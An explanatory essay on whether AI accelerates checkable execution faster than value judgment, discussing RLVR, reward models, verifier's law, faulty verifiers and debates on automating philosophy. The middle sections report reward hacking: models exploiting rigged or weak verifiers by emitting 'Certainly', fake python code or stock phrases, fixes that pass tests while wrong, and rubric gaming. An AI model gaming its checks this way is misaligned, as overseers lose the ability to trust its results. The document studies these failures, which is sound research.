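# Whether AI speeds up execution more than value judgment

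## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A recurring claim in economics, philosophy and writing on AI safety is that artificial intelligence speeds up work whose results people can check, such as engineering, logistics and data analysis, much more than it speeds up judgments about what is worth doing. If the claim is right, societies will gain the means to carry out projects faster than they form a considered view of which ones to pursue. Some writers doubt it, and some think that judgment is already the easy part. Much of the disagreement arises because the claim has several versions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

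### Terms

*Execution* means carrying out a task whose goal someone has already set. When a government orders a dam built, its engineers size the spillway and schedule the concrete, and everyone can see if the finished wall leaks. *Value judgment* means deciding which goals are worth pursuing, or what is right, when no agreed test settles the answer. Whether to build the dam at all is a value judgment, because it would supply a city with electricity but flood two villages and their graveyards, and nobody can measure how much electricity would justify that loss.

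A single job often involves both execution and value judgment. Parts of the argument about the valley can be checked, such as how many households would have to move and how many megawatts the turbines would yield. The engineering also requires a value judgment, because engineers cannot determine from hydraulics alone what chance of collapse is acceptable. A finding that AI halves the time for "policy analysis" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the analysis got faster.

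*Research judgment* means choosing which problems, experiments or results deserve effort. A geologist uses it to choose a site when she can afford to drill at only one of three. Her drill cores will later show, in part, whether she chose well, though she will never learn what lay under the other two sites. This partial check separates research judgment from value judgment. People call both "judgment", so it is easy to mistake an AI system's skill at picking experiments for skill at weighing villages against electricity.

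*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents an economic model with a similar division. In the model, computers and AI replace "implementation skills", which are close to execution, and leave two kinds of judgment that can respond differently to better tools. "Opportunity judgment", the ability to spot a chance to start or improve a process, always complements the tools, meaning that the two are worth more together. "Payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take in a given state, may not complement them. Opportunity judgment resembles research judgment, while payoff judgment is closer to value judgment but broader, since knowing what to do often depends on experience and has little to do with values.

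*Deliberation* is the process by which people, alone or in a group, reach a considered value judgment. Examples include a couple in one of the villages discussing whether to take the compensation, and a year of public hearings.

The *acceleration factor* of a piece of work is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality. A feasibility study that used to take ten months and now takes two has a factor of 5. If the two-month study misses a fault in the rock, the factor is lower, and it may fall below 1 once the time spent on repairs is included. Equal quality is even harder to establish for deliberation, because comparing quality takes a test, and a value judgment is by definition a question on which people have no agreed test. Research on execution therefore tends to produce numbers, while research on deliberation relies on proxies. The lack of a measured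 speed-up in deliberation does not show that the speed-up is small.

### Why the ratio matters

If AI speeds up execution by a factor of 10 and deliberation by a factor of 2, one calendar year holds what used to be ten years' worth of projects and two years' worth of deliberation. Each year's worth of projects then gets about ten weeks' worth of deliberation instead of a year's worth. In general, if execution speeds up by a factor of *E* and deliberation by a factor of *D*, each project gets *D/E* of the deliberation it used to get.

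*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that if every process since 1925 had run ten times faster, the same events would have happened in the same order, only sooner. But speeding up technology alone is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. The paper compares this to a century with all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

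A factor as low as 2 for deliberation may look rigged, but it takes only a modest assumption to get there. Some of the process must still happen at human speed: villagers have to hear one another out, and a hearing needs a notice period. Call this the *human-time remainder*. If it makes up a share *h* of the original time, and AI speeds up everything else by a factor *s*, then

overall factor = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

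which can never exceed 1/*h*. If half of the process has to happen at human speed, the factor stays below 2 however fast the AI is.

The same formula applies to execution, which is a difficulty for the claim. Speeding up a project by a factor of 10 requires that less than a tenth of its original duration be work that cannot be sped up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself expects faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. For an actual dam, construction might well be the slow part, since concrete has to cure, and AI could shorten the argument over the valley by more than it shortens the construction. The balance looks very different for software, so the size of the ratio, and even its direction, has to be determined case by case.

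Suppose the factors are equal, at 10 each. Every project gets as much deliberation as before, but people have only one calendar year to adapt to ten years of change. A resettled farmer has one year to learn a new trade before the next decade's worth of projects arrives, and a parliament with a four-year term sits through forty years' worth between elections. Equal factors would be harmless only if people also aged, learned and changed their minds ten times faster, so that all of history sped up together. The same paper calculates that at a tenfold pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with about 20 minutes for President Kennedy to settle his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a quite different and far riskier course.

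### Three versions of the claim

The *capability version* is that AI systems become competent at tasks with checkable feedback (a signal that shows quickly, reliably and with little effort whether a result is good) before they become competent at value judgment. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of the idea. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. The same trial and error does not work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her winning would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expected machine learning, which is trial and error on an enormous scale, to widen the existing gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals.

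That contrast differs slightly from the one between execution and value judgment. Another of the post's pairs compares reducing *reported* crime with preventing crime. Whether crime has fallen is a question of fact, though a hard one to answer. Value judgments are the extreme case of things that are hard to measure, and an AI system could get much better at establishing hard-to-measure facts without getting any better at value judgments.

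The *throughput version* is that more projects are completed each year, while considered value judgments do not keep up. It does not follow from the capability version, and the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) shows why. In the model, the cost to automate a task falls steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost to verify the result barely falls, because it depends on human time and experience. The paper uses the term Measurability Gap for the resulting difference between what AI agents can execute and what people can afford to check.

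The outcome depends on how firms respond to the gap. If they hold work back until someone has checked it, the checkers limit useful output and execution slows towards human speed, so the throughput version of the claim fails even though the machines are capable. If they release unchecked work, which is rational for each firm individually in the model, activity outpaces checking. Catalini and colleagues expect strong pressure towards unchecked release and fear a "Hollow Economy" in which nominal output is high but serves people's intentions poorly. This result assumes that checking stays slow. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots, but they also recommend better tools and training to expand what human checkers can do. How much these would help is an open empirical question. Checking is also narrower than deliberation, since a dam that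 passes every inspection may still be one that nobody should have built.

The *uptake version* is that people cannot absorb and endorse conclusions as fast as AI produces them. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, comes close to this version. Lovén argues that a model which ranks job applicants or writes a peer review already produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost. The scarce things are now verification, legitimacy, a reliable record of where a judgment came from, and "integration capacity": the amount of delegated judgment an institution can take in before its community stops treating its decisions as authoritative. Lovén therefore rejects the usual route to the uptake version, which starts from what Lovén calls the near-consensus view that AI lowers the cost of prediction and leaves judgment scarce. In the valley, the villagers might not accept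 an AI panel's excellent verdict the day after it is published, and ten such verdicts a week might leave them unwilling to accept any.

This argument only requires AI judgments to be "competent-looking". It works whether or not they are any good, so it does not refute the capability version. The article is also an opinion piece. It suggests things to measure, such as how often the people an institution serves dissent from its decisions, or how many choose a human-only track when they have the option, but it reports no measurements. It remains useful because it shows that the capability and uptake versions are separate claims, since a truly wise AI adviser would refute the first but might not refute the second.

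### Where the idea comes from

The general worry is much older than language models. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", and Catalini and colleagues use the same line as their paper's epigraph. The term "differential intellectual progress" comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who proposed reducing the risks of developing AI by putting intellectual work that lowers risk ahead of intellectual work that raises it. Their proposal is advice about what to speed up, while the claim about execution and value judgment is a forecast, roughly that AI will speed things up in the wrong order without such an effort.

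Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about the philosophical side of AI risk, once suggested that logic, mathematical proof and scientific method permanently sped up science and technology but gave philosophy only a temporary boost. In his account, the societies that invented these methods happened to be better than average at philosophy, and the power they gained spread their culture. But once the methods were written down, others could copy them without the philosophy, and Dai counted future AI systems among the possible copiers. He added that he was not being entirely serious. Philosophy may not have been able to get far without logic and mathematics, and nobody has a measure of philosophical progress with which to check the history. Still, his remark adds a distinction between a one-off gain and a lasting change of pace, which a single acceleration factor hides.

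Dai's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* includes the possibility that AI will accelerate intellectual progress in a wrong direction. In a more recent interview, Forethought discussed with him whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they bear on its versions very unequally.

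| Evidence | Capability version | Throughput version | Uptake version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Can explain why checkable tasks would come first; cannot give the length of the lag | Can identify the costs that decide the outcome; cannot show how fast they are falling | Can propose limits on acceptance; cannot locate them |
| Training experiment | Tests directly whether practice on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks | Shows almost nothing, since no project gets done | Shows nothing about people |
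| Workplace measurement | Shows what systems manage in real conditions, mostly on execution | Measures execution directly; seldom records deliberation | Shows whether staff use AI output, not whether they endorse it |
| Experiment with people | Can compare AI advice with human advice, as the participants or judges rate it | Can time one decision; cannot count a society's decisions | Tests acceptance directly, usually over days or weeks |
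| Case report | Shows that a given success or failure is possible | Can establish whether action came before judgment in one instance | Can show one community accepting or refusing a conclusion |

Each kind of evidence also tends to mislead in a particular way. Training experiments have to score answers to moral questions, and if the scores come from human ratings, a rise may mean only that the answers have become more pleasing. In workplaces, counts of output go up when code gets wordier or when somebody splits one task into three. Trials that compare work with and without AI can instead underestimate the speed-up, because the people AI helps most may refuse to take part if they must work without it half the time.

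In an experiment, a participant who changes his mind after ten minutes with a chatbot may have deliberated quickly or simply given in, and the shift in opinion looks the same either way. Researchers can learn more by checking whether he still holds the view a month later, whether he can state the opposing case, and whether the same chatbot could have talked him into the opposite view just as quickly. If it could have, the ten minutes measure persuasion and shouldn't be used to estimate how much AI speeds up deliberation.

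Case reports are a biased sample. People are probably more likely to write about a project that went ahead before anyone had carefully considered whether it was worth doing than about a town that used AI to think a decision through in half the usual time. These reports can show how action gets ahead of judgment, and at what point someone might have stopped it, but not how often this happens.

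## Why checkable feedback makes tasks faster to automate

The capability version of the claim starts from how developers train language models. A model that has only read large amounts of text can give both good and bad answers to the same question. Developers train it further to give good answers more often, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones many thousands of times. A short program can do this for some tasks, but for others developers have only people's opinions or a second model that imitates those opinions.

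### Training against a verifier

A *verifier* is a program or procedure that marks an answer right or wrong. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that a verifier accepts. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model.

In one round of this training, the model might get a sum, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and write eight answers. A program takes the final number from each answer and compares it with the correct result, 79.637. Say two match, so they get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. A common method then subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43), which gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the two right ones more likely and answers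 like the other six less likely.

Over many such rounds, RLVR pushes the model towards the highest average value of

*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where *x* is the question, *y* is the model's answer, and *v* is the verifier's reward, which *Tulu 3* sets to 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this training, and β sets the price of drifting. The price matters because when the developers of *Tulu 3* lowered it, the model usually drifted further and its average score across a wide set of tests fell.

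Nobody has to read any of the answers. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 questions, and the final run for its smaller model took 65 hours on eight processors. That model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all tests went from 64.4 to only 64.8. (Whether training on checkable tasks also improves judgment is a separate empirical question.)

In RLVR, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight of its answers are wrong, because they all get the same reward and subtracting the average leaves zero. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection, in which answers that do better than their group become more common. In the paper's mathematical model, RLVR can make a rare success common, but it can't produce a kind of success that the language model never shows. So even a perfect verifier doesn't help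 with a task that is far beyond the language model's ability.

### Training against people's preferences

No program can mark a condolence letter right or wrong. For tasks like that, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards the answers that a *reward model* scores highly. The reward model is itself trained on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, fitted to many such choices through the formula

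probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores predict an even split between two answers, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. The rest works much as it does in RLVR, with *r* in place of *v*.

Collecting human choices takes time, but a reward model trained on them can then score an essay on the ethics of resettlement about as quickly as a program can check a sum. The score predicts which answer people would choose, which may not be the better one. And since the formula contains only the difference between two scores, adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The reward model can therefore rank two answers, but it can't show that both are wrong.

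### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed a general rule: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
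3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely (low noise).
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, rather than only pass or fail them.

Ordinary tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. Four examples are fixing a bug on a booking website, planning tomorrow's routes for forty delivery vans, forecasting next quarter's sales, and deciding whether the compensation fund in the dam example should favour the families who lose the most land or those who have the least money. Wei doesn't grade these tasks, but they meet his conditions roughly as follows.

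| Condition | Code fix | Delivery schedule | Sales forecast | Whom the fund should favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes: the bug goes and nothing else breaks | Yes, once someone has set a price on lateness | Yes: the actual sales figure | No |
| Fast check | Seconds to minutes | Seconds in a simulator, a day on the road | Three months, or seconds on past data | Seconds, but the check records an opinion |
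| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, in a simulator | Only on past data | Yes, with a reward model |
| Low noise | Fair, if the tests are thorough | As good as the simulator | Poor: a bad method can get lucky | Undefined |
| Ranking | Partly, by number of tests passed | Yes, by cost | Yes, by size of error | Only by what raters prefer |

The compensation decision is a value judgment, so it fails the agreement condition. It also fails the noise condition, because a check can't track quality when people don't agree on what quality is.

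The delivery schedule does well only because someone has already decided how many late parcels to accept to save a litre of diesel. With a different trade-off, different routes would be best, and the simulator would rank them just as easily. For the sales forecast, everyone agrees on what counts as a good forecast, but the result takes three months to arrive. Training on past years avoids the wait, but it works only if next year resembles them.

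A selection effect considerably weakens the evidence for the law. Wei points out that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of those that researchers have proposed. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, the record of solved benchmarks can't show that AI is worse at them.

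A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the checker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained several small models on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked the final answers in one condition, and a language model acted as judge in another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 25.2% before this training to 41.1% with the program and 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the program but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

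The Qwen result should be interpreted with caution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which the same model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, not much less than the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, while a comparable Llama model could do this for under 4%. Researchers still dispute the explanation, but some of the improvement that looks like learning from a verifier clearly has another cause. The Llama result is better evidence for verifier's law, though the gain there is only about three points. The wider literature adds little evidence, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used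 a Qwen model.

### What a faulty verifier does

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* (its false-positive rate) and rejects a right answer with probability *b* (its false-negative rate), and suppose that nothing else about the answer affects these chances. If the model is right with probability *q*, it earns rewards in two ways. Right answers that pass contribute *q*(1 − *b*), and wrong answers that slip through contribute (1 − *q*)*a*. Together that makes

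expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*

The term *a* is added for good and bad answers alike, so it cancels when training compares them. The useful part of the signal shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* of its original size.

With error rates of 5% each, the factor is 0.9. With error rates of 40% each, it is 0.2. Say the model improves from being right 50% of the time to 60%. Under the better verifier its expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and under the worse one from 0.50 to 0.52. The random wobble in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. To see the smaller rise as clearly as the larger one therefore takes about (0.9/0.2)², or twenty, times as many samples. (This holds near *q* = 0.5, where individual rewards vary equally under both verifiers.)

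Checking twenty times as many samples may be affordable when each check costs a fraction of a cent, but not when each check is a clinical trial.

Rad and colleagues show that in their theoretical model, the same factor also controls how fast an AI learns. If the factor is above zero, the AI eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets steadily worse. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors added to the rewards, they found the turning point where the theory predicted.

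Other experiments fit the formula less well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts that this would only slow learning. Developers also have limited budgets, so a model that learns more slowly may end up worse when the money runs out.

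Errors that depend on what the answer contains are much more dangerous. Suppose a question has two likely answers, a correct one that raters disagree with and a wrong one that they agree with. If raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the reward model will score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Maximizing the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), so with β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 58. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would then give the wrong one 98% of the time.

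A mild bias in the feedback can end up in nearly all of the model's answers. Training usually stops before the bias reaches every answer, but it moves the model in that direction. More raters wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained two models on sums like the one above, using a verifier they had rigged in various ways. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the accepted word was "python", they began writing imitation computer code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a sound verifier and 0.6% with the "python" rule.

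The verifier's overall error rate didn't predict how badly training would go. In another version, the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and training stalled. When it accepted them on only one side, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to give answers that were too high or too low.

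They also tried alternating the rigged verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten was enough to rescue the models that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step out of two. This suggests that occasional reliable checks can help a lot if the bad feedback doesn't directly oppose the task.

The survey describes similar results with verifiers that nobody had rigged. Some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. In one training run, the judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". This matters for value judgment because the only automatic feedback available for it usually comes from a judge or a reward model, and models can learn to exploit the mistakes of these checkers most often. Programs that compare final answers mostly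 err by rejecting good ones, which slows training but doesn't usually teach the model anything bad.

### Searching with a verifier

A verifier is useful even without any training. A model can write many candidate solutions and submit one that passes the check.

Suppose a model writes 32 candidate answers, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, and a perfect verifier will find it. Now suppose the verifier also passes 30% of the wrong candidates. On average, about three right candidates and nearly nine wrong ones will pass, so a random pick from these will be right about 27% of the time. Writing 3,200 candidates instead of 32 doesn't help, because the numbers of right and wrong candidates that pass grow in the same proportion.

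Repeating the check helps if the verifier's mistakes are random each time. Only 2.7% of wrong candidates would then pass three checks in a row, and about 80% of all those that passed would be right. If the same wrong candidates pass every time, repeating the check doesn't help.

When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the answers it accepts are less likely to be right on harder tasks. If each candidate has only a 1% chance of being right, about 3% of those that pass will be right. With a perfect verifier, generating around 350 candidates brings the chance of success back up to 97%. Cheap computing power lets people make more attempts, which is a large part of why checkable tasks benefit so much from it, but more attempts can't make up for a bad check.

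AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this kind of search on computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, a task that meets all five of his conditions. He notes that the answer doesn't have to generalise. An ordinary machine learning model has to work on cases it wasn't trained on, but a better way to pack eleven hexagons is valuable even if it doesn't help with packing twelve.

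AlphaEvolve's best-known result in logistics comes from Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Each job needs both processing power and memory, so if a machine runs out of memory, its spare processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a better scheduling rule and tested candidates in a simulator built on records of past workloads. According to Google DeepMind, the rule it found had been in use for over a year when the result was announced and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

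That is a lot of computers, but the figure comes from the company itself and measures resources saved rather than working time, so it can't be used to derive an acceleration factor. The goal was also given in advance, so the search did not involve deciding whose jobs should wait when there aren't enough machines for everyone.

Other groups have built similar systems. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a search for rules that place virtual machines on servers, using request records from Huawei Cloud. A rule scored well if it let the cluster handle many requests within its capacity. The search took 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or seven to ten hours in total. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, works on several of AlphaEvolve's packing problems and on classic logistics puzzles, such as finding the shortest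 tour through a set of cities or ordering jobs on a factory line. In all of these tasks, a computer can calculate the score without human input.

### Is checking really easier than producing?

The mechanism depends on checks being cheap compared with the work itself, and people disagree about how often they are.

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take vastly longer to solve than to check. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) proves a related result, that finding true statements about how a program behaves is harder, in a precise sense, than checking proposed ones.

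But sudoku is a poor guide to problems in general, because it belongs to a class of problems defined by being easy to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

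One reply is that a customer doesn't have to accept work she can't check. If a contractor delivers a program so tangled that nobody can tell what it does, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one or a proof that it works. She can also have a second AI system look for faults, since a fault is usually easy to confirm once it's been found.

This reply works well when the worry is a particular fault, but less well when she needs to know that there are *no* faults. "This code has no security hole" is a claim about every possible input, and a dishonest contractor only has to hide one hole where she won't find it. Sending back everything that is hard to check also means rejecting some good work. That loss could be large if the hard-to-check work is also the most valuable, as it may well be for advice on what a city should do with its money.

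Even the code fix in the table is less checkable than it looks. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software bugs with tests meant to show whether a fix works. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an automated attacker, allowed several attempts, found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the bugs sampled. Most programmers aren't trying to fool their own tests, but training rewards a model for any fix that passes.

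Slow feedback also makes execution tasks harder to automate. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. If each of the 300 rounds in the Huawei search had required that wait, the search would have taken 23 years instead of ten hours. Testing many mixes at once helps, but not when each round has to build on the results of the one before. Feedback on a dam's spillway is even slower, because the real test is a flood that might come once in a thousand years. Engineers rely instead on simulations and scale models, which are only as good as the physics and rainfall records behind them.

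The mechanism favours tasks with fast and reliable checks, rather than execution in general. Those tasks include most of software and much of scheduling, but not a good deal of engineering. Wei thinks the speed of iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks also moves, because people can build verifiers where none existed. Wei's examples are answer keys for mathematics problems and test suites for code, which take effort to create once and then make every later check easy. A more recent approach, which the survey also covers, is to write a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and have a language model mark each item. A rubric for medical advice might include asking about other medication. Rubrics make it possible to check tasks that have no single right answer.

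However, the judge may mark a rubric item wrongly, or the rubric may list the wrong items. In one medical experiment in the survey, the share of newly credited items that a weak judge shouldn't have credited rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share did not rise. Yet when other language models compared the answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of the prompts. In their judgment, training had apparently made the model better at satisfying the rubric but worse at giving advice.

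Formal mathematics has the same weakness in a milder form. A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. In mathematics and medicine, experts can usually spot and fix a bad statement or rubric. But a rubric for the compensation fund would have to set in advance how much weight to give lost land relative to poverty, so unless there is some other way to check ethical judgments, whoever writes the rubric has already made the decision.

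## Whether value judgment lacks feedback

A year after a dam's compensation fund pays out, its managers can find out how many families have resettled, what they earn and how many are still angry. But these figures can't settle whether the managers were right to favour the poorest families over those that lost the most land, because people who disagree about that also disagree about which figures matter. So value judgment gets plenty of feedback, but interpreting it requires further value judgments. Writers on AI dispute whether this makes value judgment a different kind of problem from engineering or just a harder one, and whether anything could replace a verifier.

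### Dai's argument about method

Wei Dai's argument is about philosophy in general. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when they face a question they have no established method for answering, such as whether insects matter morally. Some of these questions have little to do with values, but value judgments fit his description well because there is no agreed way to test them.

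Dai thinks philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but painfully slowly. He therefore thinks people have gained the most from it by using it to find faster methods, as when they used it to work out how to do science instead of settling scientific questions one at a time. He thinks they should now try the same with philosophy itself, through *metaphilosophy*, the study of what people do, or should do, when they philosophise. The aim would be to understand this about as well as people now understand mathematics or science.

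Philosophy is understood far less well than mathematics or science. Dai points out that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Both are far from perfect, he says, but nothing remotely like them exists for philosophy. He thinks this better understanding of mathematics and science helps people make faster progress in them and helps developers make AI good at them. The methods people use in philosophy also don't look much like those of science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), by a blogger who writes as strawberry calm, quotes Dai's conclusion from 2023 that it would be "suspicious" if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

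This is a reason not to assume that success in one field will carry over to the other, which is a weaker claim than predicting that AI will be bad at philosophy. In a June 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed the practical question of whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

Dai also compares philosophy to a *general Turing machine*, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops. A general Turing machine may run forever, and it can go back and change what it has printed. It solves a problem if its answer eventually stops changing and is correct, but an observer can never tell whether it has made its last change. Philosophers may likewise already have the right answer to some question without knowing it. This is a serious problem for training,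 because developers can't reward a model for reaching the right answer if nobody can tell when it has.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared language models doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands. Image generators at the time could draw convincing landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers. One reason was that their training data contained few clear pictures of hands, and good philosophy is similarly scarce in the data that language models learn from. Dai expected image generators to get better at hands, because anyone can spot a bad hand, people understand anatomy, and developers can photograph more hands as needed. He thinks people have no such remedies for philosophy. Good examples take a long time to produce, and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving. He later added that image generators had become much better at hands, which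 fits his prediction about hands but doesn't test his claim about philosophy.

A commenter objected that AI systems might learn philosophical skill from existing books and human ratings. If they didn't, the commenter argued, people would notice and wouldn't give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that he was uncertain about much of this, but that AI systems optimised for persuasion might produce bad arguments that people don't know how to resist. The objection is convincing for crude mistakes but less so for arguments that are slightly worse than they sound, because users would need the philosophical skill they were relying on the AI to provide in order to notice the flaws.

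The commenter also asked why philosophy deserved special attention, since a bad economic policy can look good too. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

### Is philosophy just another science?

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and denies that it is exceptional. According to a New Humanist review of his book *Doing Philosophy*, he divides the sciences into natural ones, which study things like electrons and cells, and non-natural ones such as mathematics and logic, which study things like numbers and laws of inference.

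Strawberry calm's post applies Williamson's view of philosophy to AI. Williamson thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. If the methods overlap that much, an AI system that can carry out the methods of science should also be able to carry out those of philosophy. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through a few visionaries. In that case, many copies of an AI system could work on small pieces of a philosophical problem at once, as they could in chemistry. Strawberry calm still thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but without much confidence.

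One reply to Williamson is that the label doesn't matter. A believer could defend most of the same claims about religion, and they wouldn't show that AI is about to automate theology. What matters is whether philosophy also has the features that let AI improve at science, the most important of which is feedback. The dam's wall will crack if its engineers have false beliefs about water pressure, but it can stand and supply electricity every day for a century even if the government has a false belief about what it owes the villagers. Similarly, an AI system that came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would fail at almost everything it tried, while one that came to believe it had a duty to spread some cult might do very well.

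Mathematicians don't run experiments either, and Williamson is right that a subject can make steady progress without them. But mathematicians have proofs. Dai observes that a proof can settle any mathematical dispute, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing its flaws, whereas no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every philosophical dispute. So the important difference is whether people have a way to settle their disputes, which a subject can have without experiments.

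Another response is that moral beliefs do get tested against reality. In the comments on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one reader argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that good philosophy should make a person more capable in the world. The reader expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified that way. The reader answered that acting in the world had taught them more about their own values than reading or thinking could have in the same time.

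That is plausible, since someone who thinks she values independence above everything may learn otherwise after a year of living alone. But companies and societies reward beliefs that help them survive, whether or not those beliefs are right. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in states that built roads and won wars. People can learn from experience that they can't live by a certain moral view, or that it makes them miserable, but many bad views pass both tests.

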